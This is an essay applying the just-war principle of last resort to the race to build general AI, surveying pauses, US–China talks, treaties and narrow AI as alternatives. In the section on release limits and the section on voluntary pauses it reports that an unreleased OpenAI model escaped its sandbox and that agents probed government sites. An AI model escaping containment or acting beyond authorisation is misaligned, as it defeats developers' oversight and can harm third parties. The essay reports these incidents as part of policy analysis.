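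An alternative also needs enough resources to be tested fairly. We learn little about border defence from a stretch of border left unguarded. One check is to compare what a state committed to the alternative with what it was prepared to commit to the war. If it gave the alternative only a tiny fraction of the troops, money and attention, it has not shown that the alternative could not work.

Many alternatives to war need other parties to take part. An embargo needs the target's trading partners, and talks need negotiators on both sides with the authority to make concessions. The state trying the alternative must also act in good faith. Preparing for war during talks isn't proof of bad faith, since a credible threat can help negotiators. But attacking between agreed rounds makes it hard to claim that the talks were a real attempt. If other states refuse to take part, a government may conclude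 that the alternative is unavailable for now, but not that it would fail with their help.

Lastly, the government should state in advance what would count as failure. Otherwise, supporters of war can treat any setback as the end of diplomacy, and opponents can treat any new meeting as progress. The failure has to concern the just cause, so refusing inspectors access to a suspected weapons site might count, but refusing an unrelated demand should not. An adversary who knows the deadline may stall until the last day and then make a token concession. The government can make this harder by also specifying a result, such as access for inspectors to three particular sites by 1 March.

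## The argument that racing to build general AI is necessary

Governments defend wars by saying that nothing milder would work, and some politicians now defend racing to build general AI in much the same way. When President Trump was asked in September 2026 whether he would support slowing AI down, he answered "China", according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). He added, "Whoever wins AI wins." That week, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, according to Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026).

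The argument has three premises:

1. A grave harm will probably occur unless we build general AI first.
2. No less harmful alternative would prevent it well enough.
3. The harm is bad enough to justify the risks of racing.

The second premise is a claim about necessity and the third is about proportionality.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out what people usually assume when they argue that racing is necessary. They assume that general AI is feasible soon, and that whoever controls it while rivals don't will have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. They also assume that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing for it or soon will be. The paper quotes one person who thinks this way, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that "the free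 world's very survival will be at stake".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat racing mainly as a question of national self-interest. They note that a moral case would also have to show that one country's victory is much better for the world. Last resort is a moral condition, so it applies to the moral case. A government cannot justify endangering everyone else by showing only that racing is good for its own citizens.

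Some people accept much of the argument but not its conclusion. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he also wants the industry to slow down. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that even this concedes too much.

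Hardly anyone seems to have applied last resort to the race to build general AI. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would allow airstrikes on forbidden AI projects only as a "last resort", after diplomacy has failed. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes closer by applying the proportionality test from human rights law to AI development. Just war theorists may not accept the results of applying last resort to racing.

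### Necessary for what?

People cite at least four ends to defend racing to build general AI, and Uniacke's question about what a war is necessary for applies to each of them.

The most common goal of racing is to keep a rival state from taking the lead. An agreement not to build general AI would achieve this if each side could verify that the other was complying. Deterrence might also achieve it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states threaten to sabotage any project aimed at superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people. States would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and keep missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but might lead to nuclear escalation, so deterrence is not clearly milder than racing.

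Whether racing is necessary depends on how the government defines this end. A mutual halt would be enough to prevent China from dominating the United States, but no agreement on equal terms could make the United States dominant, so racing becomes necessary for that aim almost by definition. To justify pursuing dominance, the government would have to show that it is worth the risk, which is much harder than showing that Chinese dominance would be bad.

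It is also unclear how much a rival would gain by being slightly ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that domination might require a large lead, which would be hard to keep because competitors could steal the leading models. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models becomes military domination. Finishing a few months behind would be a setback but not a catastrophe if such an advantage doesn't lead to domination.

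A second end is to have careful developers in the lead. Aschenbrenner argued that if the United States had a "healthy lead", it could use some of it to work on safety. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company sets an example that others copy to attract staff and customers. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says it works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading. So even on his account, being first helps but isn't necessary, and it has the drawback of speeding up the whole field.

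Rules that bind every developer might serve this end better. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to check his claim that the world needs Anthropic at the front, though it doesn't refute him.

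The third end is curing disease. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case for speed on these grounds. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence arrived safely. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it now raises life expectancy when

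(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as *x* is below about 97%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it leaves out the option of waiting. If launching now carries a 20% risk and two years of safety work would halve it, launching now gives an average of 1,120 more years of life, while waiting gives about 1,200. The figure for waiting accounts for the almost 5% of people who would die in the meantime, based on Bostrom's figure of 40 years and a constant death rate. Launching now is therefore the worse choice in this case, even though a 20% risk is far below his limit.

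Bostrom includes the option of waiting in his fuller models, where the best delay is typically a few years at most unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. He counts only people alive today and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. His argument also gives no country a reason to be *first*, since a cure would work equally well whoever discovered it.

Slower development is one alternative means to this end. Another is AI built for particular jobs such as medical research, which Anthony Aguirre defends in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Nobody knows whether such tools could cure ageing, but on Lazar's test they only have to do well enough that the extra benefit of superintelligence would not justify its extra risk.

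The last aim is to reduce other catastrophic risks. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could counter new bioweapons and help prevent wars. Amodei expects careful AI to be among our best defences against careless AI. Specialised tools might also reduce some of these risks, and racing could make some of them worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race would make war more likely, because each side would find it harder to judge the other's strength and might fear being overtaken.

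An alternative can therefore fail for one end and serve another:

| End | Might serve it | Would probably not serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a rival from leading | A verified agreement that nobody builds general AI | A pause by one country |
| Have careful developers at the front | Safety rules that bind every developer | A pause by the careful developers alone |
| Cure disease | Medical AI tools, or slower development of general AI | A permanent ban on all advanced AI |
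| Reduce other catastrophic risks | Tools for detecting and treating new pathogens | A treaty that covers only AI |

Someone who defends racing can dismiss each promising alternative by switching to an end it does not serve. They can object that a treaty would not cure cancer and that medical tools would not restrain China, but a state could have both the treaty and the tools. If racing gets credit for serving four ends at once, we should compare it with a combination of alternatives, not with each one separately.

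### How racing can create the threat

Critics' main objection is that racing helps create the danger that is supposed to make it necessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because a country that races convinces its rival that it must race too and that a joint slowdown is impossible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that foreign governments might develop AI more recklessly to keep pace with the United States.

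The objection is strongest if the rival isn't yet racing. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They think it "may feel compelled to do so if the AI race narrative takes hold". In a speech quoted in *Please don't win the AI race*, Trump said that "America is the country that started the AI race". But public behaviour is weak evidence of what a government does in secret, and companies may be racing even if states are not. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that both were "gambling with our lives" (Mok 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

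American caution can look hostile too. Amodei's plan for slowing AI development also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes Beijing's angry response. Chinese experts told Qi, of the state-run Global Times, that Americans who want to slow down have the same aim as those who don't, which is to contain China. State media have their own reasons to say this, but it is some evidence of how talk of a race sounds in China.

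The objection changes the necessity calculation. In an invented example, a government thinks that its rival taking the lead would do 100 units of harm. It puts the chance that the rival will race at 90%, and assumes that the rival would then take the lead unless the government raced too. Racing would reduce the chance of the rival leading to 20%, but would add 30 units of expected harm from accidents and loss of control. So racing seems to avert 90 − 20 = 70 units of expected harm, much more than the 30 it adds.

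But suppose the rival is so likely to race only because the government is racing, and the chance would fall to 40% if the government held back. Racing then averts only 40 − 20 = 20 units and adds 30, so it is unnecessary. The government's mistake was to estimate the threat on the assumption that it was already racing.

A state that knowingly provoked a race may also have less moral right to endanger others to escape the consequences, much like the woman in Schwartz's case who cuts off her own retreat. Still, if the rival will keep racing whatever anyone else does, the danger is real however it arose, and racing could be the lesser evil.

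### The reply that no one can end the race alone

Defenders of racing answer that no single company or country can end the race. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 general AI projects in 37 countries. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls the passage to powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable". Aguirre thinks such inevitability is "a choice masquerading as fate".

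Game theory makes the disagreement more precise. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes the standard objection to a moratorium, which is that all states might be better off if they all stopped, but each has an incentive to carry on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this objection with the first set of payoffs below, where a higher number is better for the state. The second set represents their own view.

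| What happens | Payoff if the case for racing is right | Payoff according to the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 5 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. With the second set, joint restraint is the best result for everyone, so racing is better only if the rival races. The critics value racing less because it is dangerous and winning may not bring domination, and they value restraint more because cooperation reduces several risks at once.

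Let *q* be the chance that the rival races. With the second set of numbers, racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q* on average and holding back is worth 5(1 − *q*), so holding back is better if *q* is less than two-thirds. The two-thirds is only an illustration, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on anything but the order of the numbers. But it shows why the two sides argue so much about China's intentions, and why a state that can make its rival less likely to race should try to do so before racing itself.

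The case for racing is stronger if the rival is certain to race, because most of the danger would then exist anyway and one more competitor might add little to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do then, partly because human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would still oppose racing. They call it a "suicide race", according to Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), because they think superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, whoever built it.

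Lazar's case of the three defenders suggests that we should ask what competitors could do together, even if each can say that its own contribution is small. American AI companies are subject to one government that could slow them all, so racing each other may be unnecessary even if each would lose by stopping alone. The claim that racing is necessary is more convincing between the United States and China, because they have no common government.

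### Where the analogy with war weakens

Many of the people killed in a war may be liable, but almost none of the people endangered by the race to build general AI are. A farmer in Kenya threatens neither the United States nor China, but would die with everyone else if superintelligence killed humanity. So the people racing cannot discount the harm, and on McMahan's view they must prevent something *substantially* worse than that harm.

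With about eight billion people alive, each percentage point that racing adds to the risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that no aim could justify developing AI if the unintended result were human extinction. That is surely true if we know in advance that extinction will result, but it doesn't tell us how large a *chance* of extinction an aim could justify. If no chance were justifiable, we could not accept even a tiny risk of extinction to avoid a larger one.

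The comparison with war may be too harsh in one respect. General AI might also cure the people it endangers, whereas villagers killed by an intervening army often gain nothing. This is why Bostrom prefers the surgery analogy to the comparison with Russian roulette that critics often make. Unlike surgical patients, however, the people at risk from general AI have not been asked for consent. The analogy also fits racing to cure disease much better than racing to secure American leadership, because in the second case people in other countries share the risk but perhaps little of the benefit.

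The just cause is also harder to identify. A state that builds general AI has not attacked anyone, so racing to beat it resembles preventive war, where the danger is speculative. The rival can use the same argument. China could say that it must race because the United States might dominate it, and each side's preparations would then confirm the other's fears. Disease could never be a just cause for war, because it is not a wrong that anybody commits, but Uniacke's more general rule against needless harm in pursuit of a legitimate aim still applies when the aim is to cure disease.

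### What the two readings would require

On the exhaustion reading, someone who says that racing is necessary would have to show that the promising alternatives have failed after a fair trial, or at least that there is no time to try them. They would have to show this separately for each goal that racing is meant to serve, because the failure of a treaty is not evidence that medical tools would fail. Predicting that China would refuse to cooperate would not be enough.

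The comparative reading would allow a forecast, but the forecast would have to estimate how likely each alternative is to work, how much risk racing adds and how the rival would respond to restraint. The reading may also require trying an alternative first. Amodei wrote on 6 December 2026 that the chance of China joining a global pause was "very low", "but we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). The model of trying first supports him. If talks go on while development continues, they have almost no downside, and even a 1% chance of success could make them worth trying. If the United States stopped completely during the talks and China caught up, the talks would need a much better chance of success, as they do when an adversary arms quickly.

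Racing during the talks could undermine them, though, much as critics say the American build-up of late 1990 undermined the sanctions on Iraq. Another option is to slow down without stopping. According to The News International, Amodei wants the United States to slow down only as far as it can without letting China catch up. If that much restraint reduced the risk of disaster, the comparative reading would require at least that much from anyone whose sole aim is to stay ahead. Uniacke's second question, about how much force is necessary, here becomes how fast to go, and the aim of staying ahead doesn't justify going faster than it requires.

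The exhaustion reading is harder to apply here than in war, because a country that stops building AI during a long trial of the alternatives may lose a lead it cannot recover. Racing first is no safer in this respect, because if it ends in a loss of control, nobody will be able to try them.

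## Whether alternatives to the AI race have been tried

People have proposed at least five alternatives to racing: a voluntary pause by developers, an agreement between states, binding national limits on development, a shared international project, and narrower systems built for particular goals. By December 2026 two American companies had briefly slowed their work, and the United States and China had agreed to talk. Neither country had limited how capable an AI system its companies may build.

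### Stopping a release and stopping development

Most government action so far has dealt with releases, including the strongest American action of 2026, but a company that keeps a model from the public can still use it and train the next one. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

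The withdrawal shows that the US government can act quickly against an AI company. But it wasn't a trial of slower development, because taking a model away from customers doesn't stop its developer from training a better one.

A limit on releases also does nothing about dangers that arise before release. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that by August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a system. Many researchers worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and a company can pursue that without releasing anything.

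Chinese and European law have a similar gap. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt systems that a developer keeps to itself. The European Union's AI Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. Such rules may still slow development a little, because sales help pay for training.

### Voluntary pauses

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, published in March 2023. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. No leading laboratory agreed, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in April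 that it was not yet training GPT-5, but he made no commitment to his competitors. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company within four months.

The appeal failed, so we don't know what a pause would have achieved. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He thinks this has changed, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the refusals of 2023 are poor evidence about a pause today.

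Developers have also made conditional promises. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI first. OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and it still competes with all its rivals. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, partly because its competitors were not slowing down.

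In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a pause. One signatory warned that a bad implementation "can make things worse".

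Within weeks, OpenAI did pause some of its training. It did so in August in response to the sandbox escape, and moved resources to safety work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports a second pause in September. OpenAI had presumably resumed some training in between, so the first pause cannot have lasted long.

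*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that between the two pauses, Altman told his staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Safety may therefore not have been the company's only reason to consider slowing down.

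On 12 September the heads of four leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. The former Trump official David Sacks then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Anthropic has partly met that challenge. On 30 November it said it had moved the pretraining of its next models, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company will use the time to improve the models' alignment and protect them from theft, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.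 It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better software for detecting misuse. The pretraining delay limits development, though only at one company, while the other pause affects only releases.

The company also promised that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats an observation from Reuters that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

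Critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer, and he says the driver needs to stop. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI becomes critically dangerous six model generations after self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each generation would then delay that point by only 84 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that even the standards it wants others to copy are inadequate.

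These measures are too small and too recent to show whether slowing down works. So far there are signs of both imitation and indifference among other AI companies. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement the day before for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

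### The pause on recombinant DNA research

Scientists have paused promising research before. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that this recombinant DNA might make a common gut bacterium dangerous. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours.

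Scientists generally seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, but still ruled out a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned the recommendations into formal guidelines in 1976.

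This voluntary pause worked, but in much easier circumstances. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them depended on public grants. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so the laboratories that waited lost some months of publications rather than a market worth billions. Biologists could also carry on with nearly everything else, whereas the 2023 letter would have stopped work on several companies' main products.

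The biologists also knew how to use the time. They could specify sealed laboratories and develop weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab. AI developers have ideas for making their systems safer, but no equally clear way to contain a system that may be more capable than the people in charge of it.

The early part of the precedent also shows that scientists' public restraint did not stop a rival state from working in secret. Soviet scientists took part at Asilomar while their government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons organisation that later used genetic engineering. Stopping a government from secretly building general AI will require inspections as well as goodwill.

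The precedent shows that competing researchers can hold back from an important discovery even when someone else might make it first. It is much weaker evidence that AI companies or governments would do the same.

### Agreements between states

Governments have discussed AI safety at a series of international summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but they accepted no limits on building such models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can enforce the promise. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a general statement on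 inclusive and sustainable AI, which China did sign. The summit in New Delhi a year later set no limits on development either.

The United States and China have also held direct talks. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI but announced no agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks resumed at a higher level when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports. (The White House said that Trump and Xi had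 even agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).)

In November the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

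None of these agreements requires either country to build less or more slowly. An incident channel could still help, because each side would learn whether the other reports its accidents honestly, and a serious agreement would need some trust in those reports.

Several people have drafted serious alternatives to the AI race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty that would limit the scale of AI training, restrict some research and track the specialised chips that training needs. It would allow airstrikes as a last resort. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and colleagues, proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years. Neither the United States nor China has adopted either plan.

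Amodei suggests starting with an easier agreement. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he sees the most feasible step as a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

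By these standards, the two countries have not yet reached even the first level. Their agreement on military AI concerns who makes a decision, and no published text specifies which systems or uses would be off limits.

### Binding national limits

The US government has never limited the development of general AI by law. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests, but the order did not limit development. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

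California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to have a safety plan and a means of full shutdown before they began training, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A milder law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't restrict what they can train.

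The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, according to Berkowitz. Congress has not passed a pause or a ban.

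The White House preferred a voluntary accord, which Trump and six AI companies signed that month. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

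Trump's statements in November left a little room for rules. He said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

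The first statement makes limits conditional on China, so an agreement that bound China equally could meet that condition. The second rejects strong regulation whatever China does. If Trump means the second literally, his objection does not depend on the race, and evidence about Chinese intentions would not answer it.

Amodei has asked Congress for a law that includes a speed limit on AI self-improvement. He also wants companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Altman has said OpenAI will do the same. This access matters for any later limit because outsiders can't confirm that a company has slowed down unless they can see what it is training.

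### A shared project and narrower systems

Competitors could also end a race by building the technology together. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a single international institution that alone could develop advanced AI, while its member states banned such work everywhere else. *A Narrow Path* includes a similar laboratory. Nobody has built one, though government institutes in several countries cooperate on testing models that companies develop.

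A shared project might remove the fear that a rival will finish first. But it needs a ban on everyone else's projects, so it is at least as hard to agree on as a treaty, and its members would also have to trust one another with whatever they built.

Narrower systems have the best record of the five alternatives. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that only predicts the shapes of proteins, had done so for more than 200 million proteins by 2022. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold shows that a specialised system can do important scientific work without being able to do most other things.

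DeepMind built AlphaFold alongside its more general models, and no leading developer has given up general AI to see how far specialised tools could go. Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 to build AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. It started with about $30 million, less than a thousandth of the $40 billion funding round OpenAI had announced two months earlier. So if LawZero produces little, that will be only weak evidence that its approach can't work.

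### How far each alternative has gone

The table separates trying an alternative from trying to get people to adopt it. A treaty that no state signs has not been tried, even if its supporters have spent years asking states to sign it.

| Alternative | Furthest step by December 2026 | How far tried |
|---|---|---|
| Open appeals for a voluntary pause | The 2023 letter | Tried and failed |
| Pause or delay by one company | OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay | Tried weakly |
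| Joint pause by the leading companies | Public support for a slower pace | Untried |
| Talks between the United States and China | An incident channel and a planned dialogue | Tried weakly |
| US–China limits on development | Draft treaties by private groups | Untried, and often rejected on a forecast |
| Binding US limits on development | SB 1047, which the governor vetoed | Untried, and rejected partly on a forecast |
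| Shared international project | Written proposals | Untried |
| Specialised AI in place of general AI | Specialised AI alongside general AI | Tried weakly |

The only listed alternative that has clearly failed is an appeal, and its failure is less conclusive than it looks because an alternative that is unavailable at one time can become available later. Some of the companies that ignored the appeal in 2023 asked for a slower pace three years later, after incidents of their own.

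The untried alternatives should also be assessed separately, because some would take much longer than others. The companies could start a joint pause within days if they agreed, although they might need legal protection because competition law can forbid rivals to coordinate how fast they release products. Amodei thinks some forms of coordination will need government support. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. A treaty would take much longer, because inspectors would need ways to check what large groups of chips are doing. The time required therefore partly explains the lack of a treaty in 2026, but it cannot explain why the companies have not paused together.

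### Whether a trial would cost too much

One reply is that people will die while governments experiment with restraint. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day allows a rough test of this. Suppose general AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, and a six-week delay in training postponed that day by six weeks. About 7.1 million people would die in the meantime. At 80 million expected deaths for each percentage point of extinction risk, the delay would save more people than that if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.09 percentage points. With a two-year delay, about 124 million people would die, and the risk would have to fall by about 1.6 points.

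These assumptions greatly favour the objection, since no technology would end all deaths overnight. They also leave out future generations. Even so, waiting does harm, and the harm grows with the length of the pause. Supporters of a long pause should be able to say what safety work it would allow, though a six-week pause needs much less justification.

The other reply is that a trial would sacrifice the lead, but how much is lost depends on who slows down. A company that delays alone may fall well behind. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If they all slowed down together, none would lose its place among them, but the country's lead over China would shrink. Amodei accepts that the size of this lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. Mowshowitz, who wants far more caution than Amodei,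 agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

A limit that bound both countries, with inspections, would not necessarily make either lose its position. Talks held while development continued would carry even less risk of that. The risk of losing the lead is therefore a strong reason against a long pause by one country, but a weak one against most of the other alternatives.

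### What a forecast of failure would need

Defenders of racing can answer that trying some alternatives is pointless because everyone knows they would fail. A forecast of failure can be enough to reject an alternative, but it needs evidence, and stronger evidence when trying the alternative would involve little effort or risk.

Some evidence suggests that China would refuse to slow down. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody there was having a similar change of heart, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* notes that China called the American proposal a "Cold War tactic". But that proposal would also keep advanced chips from China, so Beijing's anger at it doesn't show how it would respond to equal limits on both countries. Two weeks later, Beijing agreed to an incident channel, which shows that it will accept some cooperation, though of a kind that requires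 it to give up very little.

CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. That may well be right, since a data centre is easier to disguise than a missile silo and AI has far more civilian uses than a warhead. But the United States and the Soviet Union did sign several of those treaties, after years of negotiation and while each had thousands of weapons aimed at the other. The comparison is therefore a better reason to expect long negotiations than to refuse to start them.

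The lack of reliable verification is a better argument, since neither country should make major concessions on trust alone. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* agree that the tools don't yet exist, so they asked the government to help develop them. A government that has made little effort to develop these tools can say that a treaty isn't ready, but it can't treat their absence as proof that verification is impossible. Similarly, the United States couldn't justifiably have stopped enforcing the containment of Iraq and then said that containment had failed.

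Those who predict that an agreement would fail should also specify which agreement. China might reject a halt to all frontier training but accept a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, or a short delay before developers use new models to help build their successors. The United States could learn a good deal by offering one of these on equal terms, with inspections in both countries. If China refused the inspections, those who predicted failure would have evidence for their view.
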